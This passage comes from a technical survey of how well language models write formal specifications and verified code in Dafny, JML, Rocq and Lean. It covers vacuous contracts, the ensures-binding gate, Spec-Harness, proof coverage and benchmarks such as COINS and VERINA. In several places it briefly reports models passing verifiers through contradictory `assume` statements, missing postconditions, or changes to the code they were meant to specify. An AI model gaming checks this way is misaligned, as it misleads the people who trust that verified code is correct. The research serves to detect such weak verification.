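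One way to combine the two approaches is to rely on the logical check only when it finds a contradiction. *Can You Check That?* (2026) describes Touchstone, a system for managing computer networks with small language models. Its check can prove that two network policies conflict but not that they are consistent. Touchstone accepts the result when the check proves a conflict and otherwise uses a weighted vote. On 500 cases it reached 98.6% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for the best small model alone. The check was not the only cause of the improvement, since Touchstone also sent 16% of the cases to a larger model. GPT-5.5 alone got all 500 right. A strong model may therefore need no solver for short, direct conflicts. The reasons to use one would be to reduce cost, to check larger groups of requirements, and to obtain a proof.

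Some requirements may be unsuitable for a solver. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, studied the OpenAI Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. They argue that translating it into logic would blur the distinctions between "may", "should" and "must", as well as its defaults and exceptions. Their system, VeriSpec, leaves the rules in English and uses a language model as the verifier. To claim that two rules conflict, the model must describe a concrete situation in which both apply and no response satisfies both, a requirement borrowed from solvers.

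VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts among 405 rules, and Xie and colleagues confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error, and wants only code in reply. Under one rule, the model should not change anything the user did not ask it to change, and under another, code should run. A contradiction found by a solver would have been certain, at least for the formulas the solver was given, whereas eight of VeriSpec's 13 reports failed the manual check. VeriSpec still found more confirmed conflicts than any of the five alternatives the researchers tested.

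## What does it show when a verifier accepts a program and its specification?

A successful verification proves only that the program meets its contract. Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers every input that the precondition allows, but how much it shows depends on the contract. Any program meets a contract whose precondition can never hold or whose postcondition is true of every output. A missing postcondition counts as one that is always true, so Dafny then proves nothing about the result. It still proves some properties that nobody wrote down, such as that the program terminates and never reads past the end of an array.

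The proof also depends on the assumptions in the file. Dafny accepts the condition in an `assume` statement without proof, so after a contradictory assumption it can prove anything. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models expert-written specifications of 77 textbook algorithms. The verifier accepted 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's Dafny programs, but only 40.3% also passed a second check for tricks like this and for algorithms simpler than the one requested.

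### A maximum function that returns 0

The task of returning the largest number in a list shows how little a contract may say. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use it with a specification in one file and an implementation in another. A good specification would define a predicate like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
    r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
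}
```

The predicate requires that the result be in the list and that no element exceed it. If the method in the other file has no `ensures` clause, the predicate has no effect, so Dafny accepts any body that runs safely, including `r := 0`.

Adding `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)` fixes this only if the predicate is right. Suppose its body is `r >= 0`. This is too weak, because Dafny would accept a method that always returns 0, even though the maximum of [5, 3, 7] is 7. If the list may contain negative numbers, the predicate is also too strict. The maximum of [−5, −3] is −3, which fails the predicate, so Dafny would reject a correct program.

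Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. Acceptance means that the verifier proves the contract as written. Reference means that the contract also mentions something that the specification file defines. Fidelity means that the specification captures what the user asked for. The method without an `ensures` clause reaches only acceptance, and the one with the weak predicate reaches reference but not fidelity.

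A rule called the ensures-binding gate tests for reference. A method with postconditions E₁, …, Eₙ passes if n ≥ 1 and at least one Eᵢ names a predicate or function from the specification file. A short program can check this on the syntax tree in less than 10 milliseconds, without a solver. Because the rule checks only names, it wrongly rejects `ensures r == 2 * x`, which describes a doubling function completely, and wrongly accepts a predicate whose entire body is `true`.

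The rule came from an audit of VCG, the group's own system for generating verified code. About 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the gate. In a typical case, the specification file defined what the result should be, but the method's contract required only `result >= 0`, and the method returned 0. Vempaty and colleagues caution that confirming the 27% would require the original records, and that the figure counts missing references, not meaningless contracts.

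### Accepted programs without postconditions

They then applied the gate to an earlier system, a chatbot described in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025). The chatbot uses Dafny without showing it to the user, who asks for a Python function in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a Dafny specification, summarizes it in English for the user's approval, and then revises its code until Dafny accepts it. A compiler translates the accepted code into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, the chatbot produced a candidate program for 144 tasks, and 127 of those programs passed all the tests.

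The main example in that paper does have a strong postcondition. It requires the result to equal a recursive definition of a sequence in which each term is the sum of the three before it. In a demonstration, Li and colleagues deliberately mistyped one step of the definition, writing n − 4 instead of n − 3. Term 3 then depended on term −1, which does not exist. The model apparently responded by adding a starting value, fibfib(3) = 1, and the new definition passed verification. The user could notice the change only because the English summary mentioned it.

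The prompt for writing specifications requires less. Its printed instructions call for a method signature and the user's test cases as `expect` statements, and the accompanying example has no postcondition. When Dafny verifies a file, it assumes that each `expect` condition holds. The condition is tested only when the program runs, so acceptance does not even show that the program passes the user's own tests.

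Vempaty and colleagues reproduced this pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on three Python benchmarks, with ten attempts per problem. The table shows acceptance and test results as shares of all attempts, and the two postcondition rows as shares of accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
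| Has any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Has a postcondition that passes the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

Most of the HumanEval programs were right, although almost none had a contract that specified correct behavior. On HumanEval+, which adds more tests to the same tasks, the pass rate fell to 77.4%. At least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs, or 22%, therefore failed a test. Some of these failures may not be logic errors, because Li and colleagues often found that Dafny's compiled data types did not match the Python values that the tests expected.

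On HumanEval, 80.2% of programs with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of those without one. Only 86 programs had a postcondition. The lower pass rate does not show that writing contracts makes code worse, because the model chose when to write one and may have done so more often for hard problems.

The gap between 99.1% and 1.9% is probably due more to the prompt than to Dafny or the model. The model was shown an example without a postcondition and wrote programs of the same shape, and Vempaty and colleagues did not test a prompt that asks for postconditions. The gate also enforces a convention of VCG, the rival system they built. Li and colleagues were not trying to follow that convention, so a program with a good inline postcondition counts against them. The share of programs with any postcondition is a fairer measure, but at 5.3% it still leaves nearly 95% of the accepted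 HumanEval programs without a formal statement of what they should return.

### References to a weak specification

VCG runs the gate inside its repair loop, so all 18,008 of its verified components refer to their specifications. This made it possible to examine what is still wrong when components have been accepted and refer to their specifications. Vempaty and colleagues used two Rust benchmarks and counted a program as fully verified only if every component had passed both Dafny and the gate.

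On MBPP-Rust, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On part of VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed. These failures could come from weak specifications or from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The study doesn't separate these causes.

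The VeriContest benchmark also checks the specifications themselves. Its Post2Exe method turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it to see whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Of the 1,316 fully verified programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which includes Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions. The other 781 had code that passed every test but a specification that didn't meet the benchmark's standard.

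### Which clause is at fault?

A developer who learns that a contract is inadequate still has to find out what to change. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, illustrate this with `changeCase`, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a contract for it in JML, a specification language for Java:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
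ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z')
        ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

The verifier OpenJML accepts this contract, although the postcondition is too weak and the precondition is too strong. The postcondition allows the method to turn `a` into `Q`, and it allows any result for a capital letter. The precondition forbids `+` and `~`, which the method handles correctly. OpenJML reports neither problem, and it also accepts `ensures true`, a postcondition that allows any result.

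An older measure makes small changes to the method and counts how many of the altered versions fail verification. On `changeCase` it gives the model's contract 0.36, the empty contract 0.09 and an exact postcondition 0.94. This ranking is sensible, but the scores don't show where the faults are. When Misu and colleagues removed the bad precondition, the score rose only to 0.39, and that gain came from a range check in the altered code that OpenJML could not prove.

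Spec-Harness gives four scores instead of one:

| Score | What the contract should do | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Accept the outputs of valid runs | The postcondition is wrong |
| Postcondition completeness | Reject altered outputs | The postcondition is too weak |
| Precondition correctness | Admit inputs that the method handles | The precondition is too strict |
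| Precondition completeness | Reject inputs on which the method fails | The precondition is too weak |

Spec-Harness computes its scores by replacing the body of the method with a stub that fixes one input and one output. For `changeCase`, the stub might take `a` and return `B`, which is wrong. OpenJML then tries to prove that the contract allows this pair, and separately that the contract forbids it. Only a successful proof counts, so a solver that runs out of time doesn't lower the score. OpenJML can prove that the contract for `changeCase` allows the wrong pair, which lowers the score for postcondition completeness. An input of `+` lowers the score for precondition correctness.

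Misu and colleagues applied this to 14,936 contracts that OpenJML had accepted. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written most of them, and two older tools had written the rest. Of these contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in about another 2.9% the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was given the AutoSpec prompt without examples, OpenJML accepted 255 outputs, and every one was the original program with no annotations. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that only 42.3% of accepted Rust files passed three checks of meaning without a warning.

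Houdini, the pruning method that deletes whatever the verifier refutes, had the highest acceptance rate but nearly the lowest rate of adequate postconditions. OpenJML accepted its contracts for 94% of the methods in one benchmark and 67% in the other, but only 2% and 0% of the methods got an adequate postcondition. This happened because the verifier assumes preconditions instead of refuting them, so pruning did not remove the bad ones, and candidates that contradicted one another stayed in the contract. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted contracts with a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input.

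### Feedback about weak clauses

Misu and colleagues also gave the four scores to coding agents as they wrote. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex and the group's own agent VeriAct ran with gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had ten tool calls per task. In one condition it could call only the verifier, and in the other it could also call Spec-Harness. The final scores came from test cases the agents had not seen. "Adequate" here means accepted by OpenJML and scoring at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures.

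| Agent and benchmark | Adequate, verifier only | Adequate, with Spec-Harness | Accepted, verifier only | Accepted, with Spec-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 52% | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 60% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 57% | 63% | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench-120 | 23% | 28% | 68% | 45% |
| Codex, FormalBench-120 | 25% | 41% | 74% | 69% |
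| VeriAct, FormalBench-120 | 25% | 28% | 87% | 68% |

The share of adequate contracts rose in all six comparisons, and the gain was statistically significant in three: both Codex comparisons and the Claude Code comparison on SpecGenBench. The acceptance rate fell in five of the six. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and in 37 tasks Claude Code submitted a contract that met the Spec-Harness target but did not verify. Comparing the two conditions by acceptance rate alone would therefore suggest that the feedback did harm, which also makes acceptance rate a risky reward for training.

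Like SpecSyn's refinement stage, Spec-Harness depends on the code being correct, because it gets its valid pairs by running a reference implementation. Its verdicts also match human judgment only roughly. Two PhD students rated 100 accepted contracts by hand, and the 0.75 threshold agreed with them about adequacy in 67 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs, a fault the two postcondition scores don't measure directly.

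### Which parts did the proof use?

Spec-Harness needs test cases, but the proof itself provides some evidence about a contract's quality. Model checkers have long screened for vacuous results, and commercial ones now do so as a standard step, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) brought a related idea, proof coverage, to Dafny.

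A verifier proves a goal by refutation. It gives the SMT solver the assumptions, the program's steps, and the negation of the goal. The solver then checks whether all of them can be true at once. If they can't, the goal follows, and the solver's unsatisfiable core shows which formulas the proof used.

Tomb and Joshi label each statement and clause so that they can trace the core back to the source code. An assumption P with label L enters the formula as v_L → P, and the solver receives v_L as a separate fact. The solver can use P only by using v_L, so the labels in the core show what the proof relied on. A part of the program whose label is missing from the core is "uncovered", meaning that it could change in any way and the proof would still succeed. What an uncovered part indicates depends on which part it is.

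| Uncovered part | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Postcondition or assertion | The proof used contradictory assumptions |
| Precondition | The proof did not need it |
| Assignment or call | No clause constrains it, or the program never reaches it |
| Loop invariant, where the loop body may assume it | It is unnecessary |

In one example, a function is specified to return a position strictly between two others, and a caller passes it the positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the specification is contradictory for this call, and Dafny uses it to prove that an element of the list [42, 43] equals 45. Dafny reports success unless coverage analysis is turned on, in which case it warns that the proof used contradictory assumptions.

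Another example is a binary search with a precondition that the list is sorted, but no postcondition. Dafny proves only that the search stays within the list, which is true of unsorted lists too. Coverage analysis therefore reports the precondition as unnecessary and both return statements as uncovered. Deleting the precondition would be the wrong repair, because the proof needs the sorted order once a postcondition requires that the search return −1 only when the number is absent. The uncovered return statements are a better sign that the postcondition is missing, and they would also appear in a program from Li and colleagues' pipeline that had no postcondition.

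An older way to find contradictions is to insert `assert false` at many points in a program and see whether the verifier can prove it anywhere. On one internal Amazon project, this produced 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 from coverage analysis. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar test for proofs in the theorem prover Lean. The test replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one, and if the proof still compiles, the hypotheses probably contradict each other. A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted the test. Its translation back into ordinary language had looked faithful, but its hypotheses could not all be true.

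Tomb and Joshi ran their analysis on four Dafny projects with almost 23,000 proof goals and got about 700 warnings. Roughly three quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions. The most serious finding was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every proof, which its developers have since fixed. So a successful verification also depends on assumptions that no user wrote. The analysis increased the average time per solver query by 20% to 73%, mainly because of a few very hard queries, while the median hardly changed. It also caused some previously successful proofs to fail.

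Coverage analysis can miss weak contracts because solvers do not always return the smallest possible core, so an unused clause may appear to be used. But even the smallest core would not reveal the weak contract for the maximum function. Proving `r >= 0` after `r := 0` requires the only statement and the only postcondition, so everything is covered.

In *ProofPulse*, Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026) measured how often this happens. Their tool also distinguishes parts that support a postcondition from parts that support only side checks, such as array bounds. They compared its verdicts with human labels for 252 Dafny programs written by GPT-4 and PaLM-2. With minimized cores, ProofPulse never classified a strong postcondition as weak, but it identified only 13 of the 34 weak ones. The reported precision for the verdict "strong" is still 0.90, because 184 of the postconditions in the comparison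 were strong.

A more direct way to show that a contract is weak is to find a second program that satisfies it but behaves differently. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for such programs by altering the original. One method in its test set computes how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given height. The method's postcondition is `result >= 0`, which the benchmark had labelled strong. The tool replaced the body with `result := 0`, and Dafny still accepted the program. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

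DafnyCert shows that a contract is strong by calling the method twice on the same input and having Dafny prove, from the contract alone, that the two results are equal. On 3,910 methods, ProofPulse's coverage measure flagged 2,873 of the 3,323 weak contracts, a much better rate than on its own test set, but also 167 of the 587 strong ones. DafnyCert found proofs for 91.3% of the methods, and for those it neither misses weak contracts nor flags strong ones.

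"Strong" in this sense means only that the contract permits exactly one result for each input. A good contract for a task with several right answers, such as finding any position at which a number occurs, is weak by this definition. For the maximum function, the incorrect contract `ensures r == 0` would be certified as strong because it permits exactly one result.

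## How can one test whether a specification says what was meant?

A contract that permits exactly one result for each input may still permit the wrong result. Detecting this requires either a person who knows the task or something that represents what was meant. Researchers use four measures of this kind to assess how well language models write specifications. A specification can get a perfect score on one measure and fail another.

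### Four measures and one postcondition

One of the HumanEval tasks, `sort_third`, is to sort the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on in a list and leave the others where they are. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, specify it with a postcondition that has three clauses:

- A: the output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.
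- B: every position that is not a multiple of three keeps its element.
- C: the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in ascending order.

Testing the postcondition requires input-output pairs. The first two pairs in the table are correct. The other two come from faulty programs, one that sorts the whole list and one that writes the smallest value into every third position.

| Input | Output | Right? | A | B | C |
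|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [9, 7, 5, 4] | [4, 7, 5, 9] | Yes | holds | holds | holds |
| [2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10] | the same list | Yes | holds | holds | holds |
| [9, 7, 5, 4] | [4, 5, 7, 9] | No | holds | fails | holds |
| [9, 7, 5, 4] | [4, 7, 5, 4] | No | fails | holds | holds |

The full postcondition accepts both correct outputs and rejects both wrong ones. Without clause A, it would still accept both correct outputs, but also the last wrong one, which is missing the 9. A test that uses only correct outputs therefore can't detect a weak postcondition.

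Adding a wrong output helps expose a missing clause only if the remaining clauses accept that output. Removing clause C changes none of the four verdicts, because A or B already rejects each wrong output. To expose the omission, one needs another faulty program, such as one that returns [9, 7, 5, 4] unchanged. The set of correct outputs can also be incomplete. If clause C required strictly ascending order, the postcondition would reject the correct output for [3, 1, 2, 3], but no pair in the table would reveal this.

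Researchers usually obtain wrong outputs by making small changes to a correct program (mutating it), as SpecSyn does, and keeping the outputs that differ from the original's. Proving that a specification is equivalent to a reference specification requires no examples, because the proof covers every possible pair of input and output.

| Measure | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalence to a reference | The reference is right, and a prover can find the proof | Good specifications that read the task differently or are hard to prove equivalent |
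| Acceptance of right outputs | The expected outputs are right | Missing constraints |
| Rejection of wrong outputs | The mutated programs make the mistakes that matter | Mistakes that no mutated program makes, and specifications that reject everything |
| Expert review | The reviewer knows the intention and reads closely | Subtle errors in formulas that look right |

Expert review is the only one of the four approaches that needs no formal substitute for what was meant, but it often ranks tools without measuring how many specifications are correct. In *Path2Spec* (2026), for example, reviewers judged whether specifications covered every behavior of a method. They gave the paper's own system an average score of 3.4 and the older SpecGen 2.4. Any specification that failed verification automatically ranked last, so these scores partly reflect verification results.

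### Testing a specification by proof

COINS, the framework of Yang and colleagues, tests specifications written for Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. A Rocq postcondition can contain phrases such as "for all positions i and j", so software cannot always run it on an example. COINS therefore inserts the example's input and output into the postcondition and asks a language model to prove the resulting statement. If Rocq accepts the proof, the specification accepts that pair. If the model finds no proof, the specification may reject the pair, or the proof may have been too hard.

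The researchers wrote and cross-checked reference specifications for all 164 HumanEval tasks, which took several person-weeks. They then gave six models from 2024 and 2025 each task's description and a correct Python program, and asked for a specification. Each specification had to compile, accept a first test and then accept all the tests, which averaged 756 per task. In the last stage, it failed if the prover could show that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs from mutated programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six at proving, was the prover for every model's specifications, with up to three attempts at each proof.

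The last column of the table divides the fourth by the second. For the human specifications, it counts all 164 as valid.

| Author of the specification | Valid Rocq | First test proved | Passed every stage | Passed, as a share of the valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 12.20% | 4.27% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 15.24% | 1.83% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 4.27% | 1.22% | 15% |
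| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 46.34% | 15.24% | 23% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 45.12% | 14.63% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 60.98% | 28.05% | 36% |
| Human experts | – | 75.61% | 30.49% | 30% |

Of the specifications written by the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 78.05% were valid and 28.05% passed every stage. But the same model could prove all the tests for only 30.49% of the specifications written by human experts. The prover's ability limits the score, so a model that wrote specifications as well as the experts would have scored about 30%.

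The cap is not exact, because some ways of writing a specification make the proofs easier. When the researchers banned recursive functions from the human specifications, Gemini proved far fewer of those specifications. Together, the six models produced a passing specification for 59 tasks, compared with 50 for the experts.

The last stage, which tests specifications against wrong outputs, removed none of the specifications from any model. Yang and colleagues infer that a specification that accepts all the right outputs is usually precise enough to reject wrong ones, at least for such simple tasks. However, this stage is lenient because Gemini first judges whether the specification accepts the wrong output, and if it answers no, that answer is not checked. The stage therefore catches a weak specification only if Gemini identifies the weakness and can prove it.

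The researchers also tried to prove that the models' specifications were equivalent to the experts', which is much harder. For 29 tasks, both the experts and the models had a specification that passed every stage. The researchers fully proved equivalence for nine of these pairs and proved one direction for three more. They inspected those three by hand and found that all were equivalent, so requiring a full proof would have rejected some good specifications.

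### Why form fails in Rocq and meaning in temporal logic

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models failed mainly by writing invalid or ill-typed Rocq, and less often by mistaking the intention. The counts clearly support this for the three weaker models, since at least 80% of their specifications did not compile. The conclusion is less obvious for Gemini, which had 36 specifications that did not compile and 82 that failed the tests.

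Those 82 specifications may not all have had the wrong meaning, because Gemini can also fail to prove the tests for a correct specification. The human specifications give an estimate of how often that happens. Gemini proved all the tests for 30% of them and for 36% of its own valid specifications, so there is no sign that its own were worse. However, the tasks for which it wrote valid Rocq were probably easier, which would raise its pass rate. Only 9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's valid specifications passed, so wrong meanings were probably common for that model.

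The three strongest models wrote 156 specifications that failed to compile, and the researchers examined them. In 45% of them the model confused types, for example by mixing Rocq's natural numbers with its integers. In 22% it used a library without importing it, and in 17% it defined a recursive function that Rocq rejected because it couldn't confirm that the recursion ends. A repair loop should be able to fix many of these errors, since the compiler's message shows where the problem is.

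Errors in meaning can be much harder to see. One task asks for the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiles but requires every occurrence of the result to come no later than any other string of that length. In the list ["a", "a"], the second "a" would have to come no later than the first, so the specification rejects every output for that list.

Studies of temporal logic have found the opposite pattern. Most of NeuroNL2LTL's formulas were well formed but had the wrong meaning. One reason is that LTL has a handful of operators, almost no types, and no libraries or recursive functions, so a model has few chances to break its rules. The intended meaning is also harder to recover from a single sentence about an aircraft or a bank than from a well-known programming task with a correct program beside it. The measures also differ, since an equivalence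 check against a reference formula counts any difference on any trace as an error, even if the model's reading was defensible, while COINS checks only the outputs in its tests.

Errors of form have since become less common. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 write Lean specifications for 189 tasks in four different setups. Depending on the setup, between 85.2% and 95.8% of the attempts passed the type checker, with the lowest rate from a plain prompt with no retries. Lean differs from Rocq, but its type system is similarly strict.

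### When the reference is wrong

*CLEVER* (2025) uses the strictest of the four measures. It adapts 161 HumanEval tasks to Lean and gives each a hidden reference specification. The model must write a specification from the task description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original experiments, the best systems completed all these steps for one task out of 161. On the specification part alone, the best result was three tasks.

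These scores were too low to distinguish one model from another, and they did not show whether the models' specifications were wrong or the proofs too hard. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on the benchmark and found a third explanation in the reference specifications, judging 80 of the 161 to be arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. People had written those references for a benchmark about correct specifications, so the audit is also evidence of how much expert review can miss. An earlier round of automatic testing had flagged only 18 of the tasks.

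The agents did far better than the systems of 2025. All the specifications from their first runs compiled, and the best agent completed the whole sequence for 59 tasks. Over several runs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote a defensible specification for 159 of the 161 tasks, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. The agents themselves judged whether a specification was defensible, although the researchers inspected Claude's work by hand.

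Faulty references explain most of this gap. But even among the 80 tasks with a sound reference, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 78 and matched the reference for only 65. Often the description allowed two readings, and Claude's specification formalized one and the reference the other. When the readings differed in its first run, Claude's specification was usually stronger, which is consistent with the references' tendency to leave out inputs outside the valid range. The researchers also asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 tasks. It wrote 290 candidates, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

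An equivalence check can also pass worthless specifications. Any two self-contradictory specifications are equivalent because neither accepts anything, so if the reference contradicts itself, a model that reproduces the error is scored as fully correct.

### Preconditions and realistic code

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, combine proofs with tests. Their benchmark contains the 189 Lean tasks that Nair and colleagues later used, each with a reference specification and, at the median, five right and twelve wrong examples. The evaluator first tries to prove that the model's specification and the reference imply each other. If the prover fails, as it usually does, the evaluator falls back on the examples. In 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification that was both correct and complete for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt. (VERINA uses "sound" for what this report calls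 complete, and "complete" for correct.)

Some of the examples test only the precondition. One task removes the element at position k from an array, which requires k to be less than the array's size. If a model writes that k must be less than the size minus one, an example where k is the last position shows that the precondition is too strict. If it writes that k must be less than the size plus one, an example where k is just past the end shows that the precondition is too weak.

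Leaving out such examples can hide a useless contract. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded all the inputs the function had to handle. The specification scored 100% on both postcondition measures. They therefore separately measure the share of required inputs that the precondition accepts, much as Spec-Harness does.

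Proving has also improved quickly since VERINA appeared. o3 could prove only 4.9% of the benchmark's reference programs correct in one attempt. In *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents given the reference specification wrote both the program and its proof for 59.3% to 77.2% of the tasks, depending on the model and method. These agents had up to three hours and $30 per task, so their results are not directly comparable with o3's. Still, a framework like COINS would probably give the same specifications higher scores today, because a stronger prover would raise the cap.

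Missing preconditions matter most when a verifier uses the contract to look for bugs. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the largest prime factor of n and assumes that n is greater than 1 and not itself prime. A model asked for a postcondition wrote that the result must be prime and divide n. This postcondition passes all the tests, which use only valid inputs. But without the precondition, a verifier also checks n = 1 and reports a bug in a correct program.

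Their task, NL2Contract, asks for preconditions and postconditions together. They compared it with a prompt that asks only for a postcondition, using ten attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. They gave CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a Python program violates its contract, 60 seconds to find either a violation on the correct program or an input that the reference precondition forbids. The table shows the share of single attempts that passed.

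| Model | Prompt | Passed the tests | CrossHair found no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | Postcondition only | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 (Chat) | Full contract | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | Postcondition only | 75.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | Full contract | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | Postcondition only | 59.1% | 11.5% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | Full contract | 73.6% | 66.7% |

Most of the difference in the last column arises because the first prompt included no request for preconditions. When the researchers added the reference precondition to both kinds of output, the full-contract prompt led by only about ten percentage points. Many of the contracts were also too weak. Only 29.9% of GPT-5's contracts both passed this check and let CrossHair expose every faulty version of the program.

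The contracts helped find real bugs. CrossHair found 14 of 31 bugs from a set of introductory programming exercises with GPT-5's contracts, and three with its postconditions alone. One contract also revealed a fault in a reference solution. The documentation specified a square root with an error smaller than a given limit, but the program also accepted an error equal to the limit. A benchmark that treated this program as correct would have marked the contract as wrong.

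HumanEval tasks are short and self-contained, which may be why COINS found so few weak specifications. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) used 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects, with about 30 lines of code on average. A set of postconditions counts as correct if it holds throughout the project's own tests, and as complete if it is correct and every mutated version of the method violates it. Each method has about 24 mutated versions.

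Averaged over prompts that contained the code, its description, or both, GPT-5 wrote correct postconditions in one attempt for 48.3% of the methods, and correct and complete ones for 25.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 62.9% and 20.7%. So one model can write correct postconditions more often than another but write correct and complete ones less often. For both models, about half or more of the correct sets were too weak to reject every mutated program, whereas COINS found no such cases. The methods are harder than HumanEval tasks, and running the mutated programs is a stricter test than asking a model to notice a weakness.

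Longer methods were much harder to specify completely. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the code, it wrote complete postconditions for 38.8% of methods under 20 lines and 7.6% of those with 40 lines or more.

Zhang and Zhai also read 50 incorrect sets from these two models. In 54% the model had misused the specification language, which agrees with the finding of COINS, and in 34% it had required something that neither the code nor the documentation supports. A short guide to the language in the prompt raised Claude's share of correct sets to 81.4%, but its share of complete ones only to 28.3%. The missing constraints were often simple. In 78% of the incomplete cases the researchers examined, the postconditions constrained the returned value too loosely, for example by giving only its type or a rough range.

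### Testing each requirement separately

A failed test shows that a specification is wrong but not which part to change. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system that addresses this by splitting the description into requirements that each state one property examples can test. For instance, "Find the most frequent element" becomes three requirements: the list must not be empty, no element may occur more often than the result, and a rule decides ties.

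For each requirement, a language model then writes correct examples, wrong outputs and invalid inputs, and the system records which requirement each example belongs to. The model drafts a Lean specification with a separate clause for each requirement, and Lean tries to prove that the specification handles every example correctly. If Lean can't decide an example, a language model judges it. Suppose the draft accepts 2 as the most frequent element of [1, 2], although the rule for ties requires 1. The record links this example to the third requirement, so the system asks the model to repair the clause for that requirement and keep the rest. Once all the examples pass, the model tries to invent new ones that the specification handles incorrectly.

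The table shows the share of VERINA tasks for which the final specification passed the benchmark's own tests, which VeriSpecGen does not have access to. All versions except the first could revise the specification up to 25 times.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Revision based on the model's own judgment | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revision based on tests, without atomic requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
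| VeriSpecGen without the final search for new examples | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen gained 27.6 percentage points over plain generation. Almost half of that gain came from revision alone, since the model reached 72.2% just by rereading and correcting its work. The remaining 14.4 points are therefore a fairer measure of the method. Tests without atomic requirements added very little for Claude and made the smaller model perform worse than it did with plain generation. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about which requirement had failed.

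The gains also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 50.7% to 72.0% and the large Qwen3-Coder-480B from 36.7% to 68.5%, but a model with 4 billion parameters improved only from 15.8% to 23.0%.

### Tests that share the misreading

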